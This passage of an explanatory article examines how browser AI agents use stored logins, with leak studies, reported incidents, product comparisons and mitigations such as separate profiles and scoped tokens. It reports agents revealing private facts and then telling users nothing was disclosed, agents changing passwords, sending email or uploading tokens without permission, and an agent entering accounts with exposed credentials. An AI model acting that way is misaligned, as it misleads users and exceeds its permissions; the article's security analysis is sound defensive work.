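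Agents that had learned the fact chose the option that revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. They chose the general option in 31.2%, compared with 87.2% for agents that had learned nothing. A preference for certain options can't explain the difference, because the researchers varied the fact and shuffled the order of the options, and agents chose a given option only 1.2% of the time when it didn't match what they had learned.

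Some agents recognised that they should keep the information to themselves but revealed it anyway. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share what it had learned, and in 56.7% of those it then revealed the information by its choice. After 34.5% of all leaks, the agent told the user that it hadn't disclosed any personal or account information.

How often agents leaked a fact varied widely with the kind of fact. After subtracting the rate at which agents chose the same option without knowing the fact, Shahriar and colleagues found that job titles, subscription levels, login settings and similar facts leaked in about 83% of sessions on average, but the name of the user's bank leaked in only 2.6%. Agents may be more cautious about obviously sensitive information. They also leaked a fact more often when the first task had required them to use it (70.7%) than when it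 had only been on the page (32.0%).

All the websites were simple test pages. The agents also kept a full record of their earlier steps, so a product that clears its memory between sites might do better. The browser profile started empty in each session, so the agent carried the facts between sites in its record, not in cookies. Logging Anna out of the first site after the agent had read the page would have made no difference. If her session had ended before then, the agent would not have learned the fact unless it could log in again.

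### Do people already hold the same authority?

One reply to these concerns is that an agent in Anna's browser gains no authority beyond her own. She can already open every account in the profile and do anything there that the agent can.

What an agent can do is a separate question from whether it needs the user to take part. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines both questions for coding agents. It lists 599 things that such an agent might do, such as deleting a file or reading stored credentials, and works out who is needed for each under different settings. When OpenAI's Codex asks the user for approval, 597 of the 599 are possible, but the agent can do only 53% of those without the user. With full access, it can do all 599 alone. The change in settings makes two more actions possible and removes the need for the user in 279 others. These figures are for coding agents,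 not browser agents, and they show what is possible, not how often it happens. But a login left open in a browser similarly removes the need for the user if the agent can act there without asking.

Sites set session lengths on the assumption that people are often absent. In the mixed example, the user makes about seven visits a day, while 43 sessions are open under one-year limits. Most of those sessions go unused for weeks, which reduces the risk that someone makes a mistake in them. An agent could go through all 43 in an afternoon, or while Anna is asleep. An idle timeout also relies on absence, because it can detect that the user has left only if activity stops when they leave.

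They also relied on the user paying attention. Someone who wanted a summary and instead saw a request for account access might stop to ask why. In Hossen's experiment, only the agent saw the request. OpenAI tried to restore the user's attention in Atlas by requiring the user to watch during some sensitive tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025).

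But human attention is limited too. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. Some of those requests were surely harmless, but people who approve nearly everything probably don't read each one closely. Attackers also trick people into approving access on genuine consent screens, even when no AI is involved. In the test with mismatched accounts, GPT-5.5 was at least as careful as many users would have been.

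Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objects to the reply for a different reason. He would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust. An AI system with the same access can't be held accountable in that way.

The reply is therefore weaker than it seems. A year-long login was chosen to suit one person's habits, and it carries more risk when an AI agent can also use it at any hour.

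### Incidents with stored logins

So far, there is little public confirmation that agents have misused logins stored in a user's browser. The best-known reports involve related kinds of access, and shorter sessions probably would not have helped in most of them.

The closest case comes from Meta's internal tests of Hatch, a consumer agent. In August, an employee reported that Hatch had gained access to Gmail and then changed the password of the employee's account on a health-tracking website without permission. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* attributes this to The Information, a news outlet, not to a statement by Meta. Hatch also reportedly sent an email without permission and moved travel points into the wrong account.

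A shorter session at the health website would have made no difference if Hatch reset the password through Gmail, since a reset doesn't require a live session. A shorter Gmail session would have helped only if it had ended before Hatch started work. But Hatch was meant to manage inboxes, so the testers would presumably have logged in again. Requiring approval before the agent changed any password would have addressed the problem more directly.

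In September 2026, Muse, another of Meta's agents, accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had expected Muse to ask before it accepted an offer, but later realised that he had set a permission to "Always", according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*. Meta denied that Muse had broken its privacy controls but promised to make the permission request clearer. The cause was a permission that stayed active after Robb had forgotten about it, as a login can. A shorter login would not have stopped Muse if the permission had carried over to the next session, but a permission that expired after a day might have.

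Anthropic has confirmed an incident outside the browser in which one of its models uploaded an engineer's stored login token for GitHub, a website where developers store code, to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic says the model took more initiative than the user intended. If the token had expired after an hour, the model could still have uploaded it, but the copy would soon have become useless.

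An agent may not need its user's logins to get into accounts. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an experimental OpenAI agent got into accounts at four online services with credentials it had found exposed on the public internet, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*. This access didn't depend on how long anyone's browser session lasted.

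OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, an optional set of protections for ChatGPT users, shortens sign-in sessions to protect against theft. Shorter sessions would also protect a forgotten account from an agent that came across it months later. They do much less when the user has just logged in and asked the agent to work there, because a session that lasts long enough for the agent to do the task also gives it time to make a mistake.

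## Limiting which logins an agent can reach

An agent can reach fewer logins if sessions end sooner, or if it runs in a separate browser that holds few of the user's sessions. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer agents that run in a separate browser like this, as well as agents that use the browser the user already has.

### How current agents treat existing logins

OpenAI's Chrome extension for Codex works in the Chrome profile where the user installs it, with access to every login there. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, as it stood in June 2026, Codex asks the user before it interacts with each new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. Chrome gives the extension access to data on all websites, so only OpenAI's software enforces the site-by-site limit.

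Claude in Chrome also uses the accounts already signed in. By default in its newer side panel, Claude checks its own actions and asks the user about only some of them, according to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Users can switch to approving every action or to a mode without approvals. Anthropic says that in every mode Claude needs explicit permission to grant an authorisation, a step Hossen's test agents took without being asked.

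Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating office work, has had its own browser since August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes it as "Claude's browser, not yours". The browser starts without logins but offers to copy cookies from the user's browser so that sites open already signed in.

Anthropic has changed which sites that copy includes by default. On 26 August, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, banking, email and single sign-on sites were unchecked by default. By 25 November, every site was selected at the start, with banking, email and sign-in providers labelled and listed first. Someone who accepted the list unchanged in November would therefore have copied their email login into the agent's browser, which the August default prevented. Employers can switch the import off, but Anthropic told administrators in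 November that cookies staff have already imported stay until the user clears them or they expire.

ChatGPT has two separate browsers. As of July 2026, the one in the desktop app keeps its own cookies and can manage passwords, but doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The other is a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. In July it could save cookies, but OpenAI did not let it sign in to websites. OpenAI began allowing sign-ins on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

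| Agent | Date of the description | Logins at the start | What happens to new logins | Asks before using a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Chrome extension | June 2026 | All in that Chrome profile | Stay in the profile | Yes, by default |
| Claude in Chrome | August to November 2026 | All in that Chrome profile | Stay in the profile | Yes, by default |
| Claude Cowork's browser | November 2026 | None, unless the user imports cookies | Stay for later tasks on that computer | Yes |
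| ChatGPT desktop browser | July 2026 | None | Stay until the user clears them or they expire | Yes, by default |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | November 2026 | None | Stay in the cloud until they expire or the user clears them | Yes, by default |

The companies let websites decide how long a login lasts. In the cloud browser, a login "will persist for future tasks until it expires", according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. At a shop with a 90-day idle timeout, the login expires 90 days after the agent's last visit.

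OpenAI used to offer a clearer choice in Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported that users could control the agent's logins site by site. Atlas also had a logged-out mode in which, OpenAI said, the agent used no existing cookies. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. The separate browsers start out much like that logged-out mode, but they gain logins as people use them.

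### A separate profile for the agent

A user can get a similar result in Chrome by creating a second profile and logging in only to the accounts a task needs. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommended a separate profile without banking, healthcare or government accounts. That advice is looser than one profile per task, since the profile could still be logged in to dozens of shops and social networks.

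According to OpenAI's instructions, Codex works in the profile where the user has installed its extension, so the extension has to be in the new profile and not in the everyday one.

Suppose Anna wants an agent to return a pair of shoes. It has to find the order, give a reason and download a label. The refund goes to the card she paid with, so the agent doesn't need her bank login. It doesn't need her email login either, because if the shop emails the label, she can print it herself.

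She could log in to the shop with a password or with "Sign in with Google", a form of single sign-on, in which a login at one company opens accounts at others. The table assumes that most of her sites keep logins open for a year.

| Account | Everyday profile | Separate profile, shop password | Separate profile, Google login |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | Live | Live | Live |
| Gmail | Live | Login form | Live |
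| Social network | Live | Login form | Login form, unless she uses Google to log in there |
| Other shops | Mostly live | Login form | Login form, unless she uses Google to log in there |
| Bank | Login form, perhaps with a saved password | Login form | Login form |

The Google login undoes much of the separation because it leaves a Google session in the new profile. That session gives the agent access to Anna's email and probably lets it start sessions at other sites that accept the same login. Anna can avoid this by setting a password at the shop itself, if the shop allows it.

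Saved passwords can undo the separation too, because Chrome may copy them to the new profile if she signs in there and turns on syncing. The Codex extension can also ask for her browsing history, which may include activity from her other signed-in devices, though OpenAI says Codex asks each time and offers no permanent approval. An agent that can read files on her computer might also be able to access the everyday profile directly.

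A separate profile doesn't protect the account inside it. The agent could still return the wrong shoes or change the delivery address, so limits on its actions there matter more than the number of logins. In August, Anthropic barred Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode, and in November OpenAI said the cloud browser asks for confirmation before a payment or another step that is hard to reverse.

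Setting up the second profile takes Anna a few minutes and one extra login. She also has to remember to use it, and she may be tempted to log in to her email there, then her calendar, until it has nearly as many logins as the first.

### Copying a login or starting a new one

Cowork's cookie import saves Anna an extra login by copying her existing session into the agent's browser. If she imports the shop's cookie, both browsers send the same string, and the shop may record them as one session. In that case, ending the session logs out both browsers. If the agent's browser had its own login, she could end it separately at a site that lists her sessions.

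A copied login may also stop working, because the import probably doesn't include hardware-bound keys. And a copied remember-me token could set off the theft warning at a site that uses Jaspan's design.

OpenAI took a different approach when it closed Atlas. In *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, last updated around late October 2026, it advises people to log in again in their new browser and not to share cookie or session files with anyone.

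### A fresh login for each task

An agent could also start every task with no access to the account and have the user approve a new login. The password manager 1Password offers this with Claude. The feature was in beta on Macs as of July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*.

When Claude reaches the shop's login page, it requests the login from 1Password. Anna sees which login Claude requested and approves it with her fingerprint. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the form and submits it. If the login fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude starts reading again. 1Password keeps the approved login in memory only, and discards it when Claude reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most.

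The nine-hour limit applies only to the password. After a successful login, the shop sends its usual cookie, which can keep the account open for another 90 days unless someone logs out. Using the cookie requires no approval from 1Password. 1Password lists as an accepted risk that, after login, only the agent's own safeguards govern what it does on the site.

Nor does the fresh login close anything else. 1Password for Claude requires Claude in Chrome, so in Anna's everyday profile the agent would still have all her other sessions. The mixed example of 50 accounts, about 43 of them live under one-year limits, shows how little the approval changes without a separate profile:

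| Anna's arrangement | Live accounts during the return | Live accounts in that browser a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | About 43 | About 43 |
| Everyday profile, new login at the shop | About 43 | About 43 |
| Separate profile, cookies kept | 1 | 1 |
| Separate profile, cookies deleted afterwards | 1 | None |

1Password protects saved passwords, but a separate profile may not. While an agent controls a tab, the 1Password extension removes its suggestions from the page, so the agent can't click a login Anna hasn't approved. Passwords saved in Chrome don't get this protection.

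For each task, Anna has to answer one prompt and scan her fingerprint. 1Password warns that the method may not work as intended on sites with social logins, such as "Sign in with Google". The method also doesn't support passkeys, so someone who has moved to them for better security would have to log in by hand.

### Deleting cookies and signing out

The last row of the table depends on someone deleting the cookies. Anna can do this in the settings of the ChatGPT desktop browser. In the cloud browser, OpenAI lets her clear cookies for one site or all sites, and the next task then needs a new login.

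Deleting a cookie doesn't end the session on the server. That matters only if another copy of the cookie exists, for example in the browser she imported it from or with a thief. To end the session on the server too, she should log out of the shop before clearing the cookies, though some sites accept old cookies even after logout.

OpenAI cautions former Atlas users not to assume that uninstalling the browser deletes its data. Someone who tried Atlas for a week and then uninstalled it could still have that week's login cookies on disk.

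Cleaning up also does not remove any password saved in the agent's browser, disconnect any app the agent connected to the account, or undo what the agent has already read. Anna then has to log in again for the next task. That hardly matters for a return once or twice a year, but for an agent that checks an account every morning, it would mean about 365 logins a year.

With remote sign-out, Anna opens the account in her own browser and tells the site to end the agent's session, or all sessions but her own. This is the most useful option when she can't reach the agent's browser or no longer remembers which one she used. Notebookcheck claims that users can't sign the cloud browser out from the website and have to clear its data in ChatGPT. That seems too sweeping, because a site that revokes sessions on its server should reject the cloud browser's cookie too.

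Anna can end the agent's session on its own only if the site offers that option. If the only button ends every session, she has to log in again on her phone and laptop too. A remote sign-out may also miss apps with their own refresh tokens, and an agent that still has the password can log back in. If the agent worked in her everyday profile, it shared her session, so signing it out signs her out too.

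### Usefulness and handed-over passwords

One objection to limiting logins is that people want agents for the tasks that need them. OpenAI, for example, added logins to the cloud browser within about two months of describing it without them. Of the seven sample tasks the company listed in November, at least three need an account: tracking a parcel through a connected email account, comparing plans with a utility company, and updating accounting records.

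But none of those tasks needs 43 accounts. The parcel needs one email account and perhaps one carrier account, and the utility plan needs a single login. So the objection is fairly weak against an agent with one or two logins, though it is strong against an agent with none. It is stronger for open-ended requests, such as "sort out my travel next month", where neither Anna nor the agent knows in advance which sites it will need. The agent would have to stop at each new login, and Anna would lose some of the time she hoped to save.

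If an agent stops too often for logins, people may tire of the prompts and give it their passwords. In many current set-ups, according to SecurityBrief, users either share their credentials with the agent or step in at each prompt. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension* let Claude handle password submissions unsupervised, and said afterwards that they might not know when it had logged them in to an account.

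Secure login forms partly answer this objection. With 1Password, or the form OpenAI shows for its cloud browser, users can conveniently log the agent in without showing the model their password. OpenAI also has a second model check each login request for signs of phishing before the form appears. But people will still approve some prompts without reading them.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the agent's own browser logged in to accounts the agent uses every week, and to log in afresh and clean up afterwards for an account it needs once. Email should get a fresh login each time, even if the agent uses it often, because it can be used to reset other passwords.

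### What sites could change

An absolute timeout is the simplest measure for a site because it doesn't require detecting agents. If every site in the mixed example logged people out 30 days after login and had no idle timeout, about 22 of the 50 accounts would be live at any moment instead of 43, but the user would log in about 270 times a year instead of seven. Most of that burden would fall on people who never use an agent.

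Sites could instead shorten only the sessions that agents use. A shop might keep people logged in for a year but log out an identified agent after an hour, which is enough time to return a purchase. This is feasible for some cloud browsers. For example, OpenAI tells website operators how to let its cloud browser through, so a site can evidently recognise that browser and apply the shorter limit at login.

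An agent in the user's own Chrome is much harder to spot. Hossen points out that such an agent loads and submits the site's real forms in a valid session, so the usual defences against forged requests can't tell it apart from the user. According to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the extension has a Chrome permission that lets it identify itself to Anthropic's servers. A shop would need the extension to identify itself to the shop's servers too.

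Agent makers have little reason to identify their agents to sites. An agent that identified itself would get shorter sessions, or none at all at some sites, while a competitor that did not would work normally. The one-hour limit would apply mainly to the best-behaved agents. Sites could change this by offering identified agents something in return, such as an exemption from the tests that block automated visitors.

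Delegated access gives more control, because the agent doesn't use Anna's session. Through OAuth, the shop could issue a token that expires after 24 hours and lets the agent read one order and start a return for it. The agent couldn't use the token to order anything or read her other purchases. The shop would know which requests came from the agent, and Anna could cancel the token without logging out. Watson's draft would also let the shop tell the agent when the approval ends.

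The expiry has to cover any refresh token too, or the agent's access could outlast Anna's own session. She would also have to approve the access herself instead of letting the agent do it.

Shops would have to build such access one task at a time, and a small shop may never do so. Parts of it already exist. In November, OpenAI advised users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser when the app could do the task. Websites can also offer tools that ChatGPT discovers when it opens a page in the desktop browser. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use its regular browsing when a site has no suitable tool. If that browser is signed in to the shop, the agent can again reach Anna's full account, for as long as the shop lets her session last.
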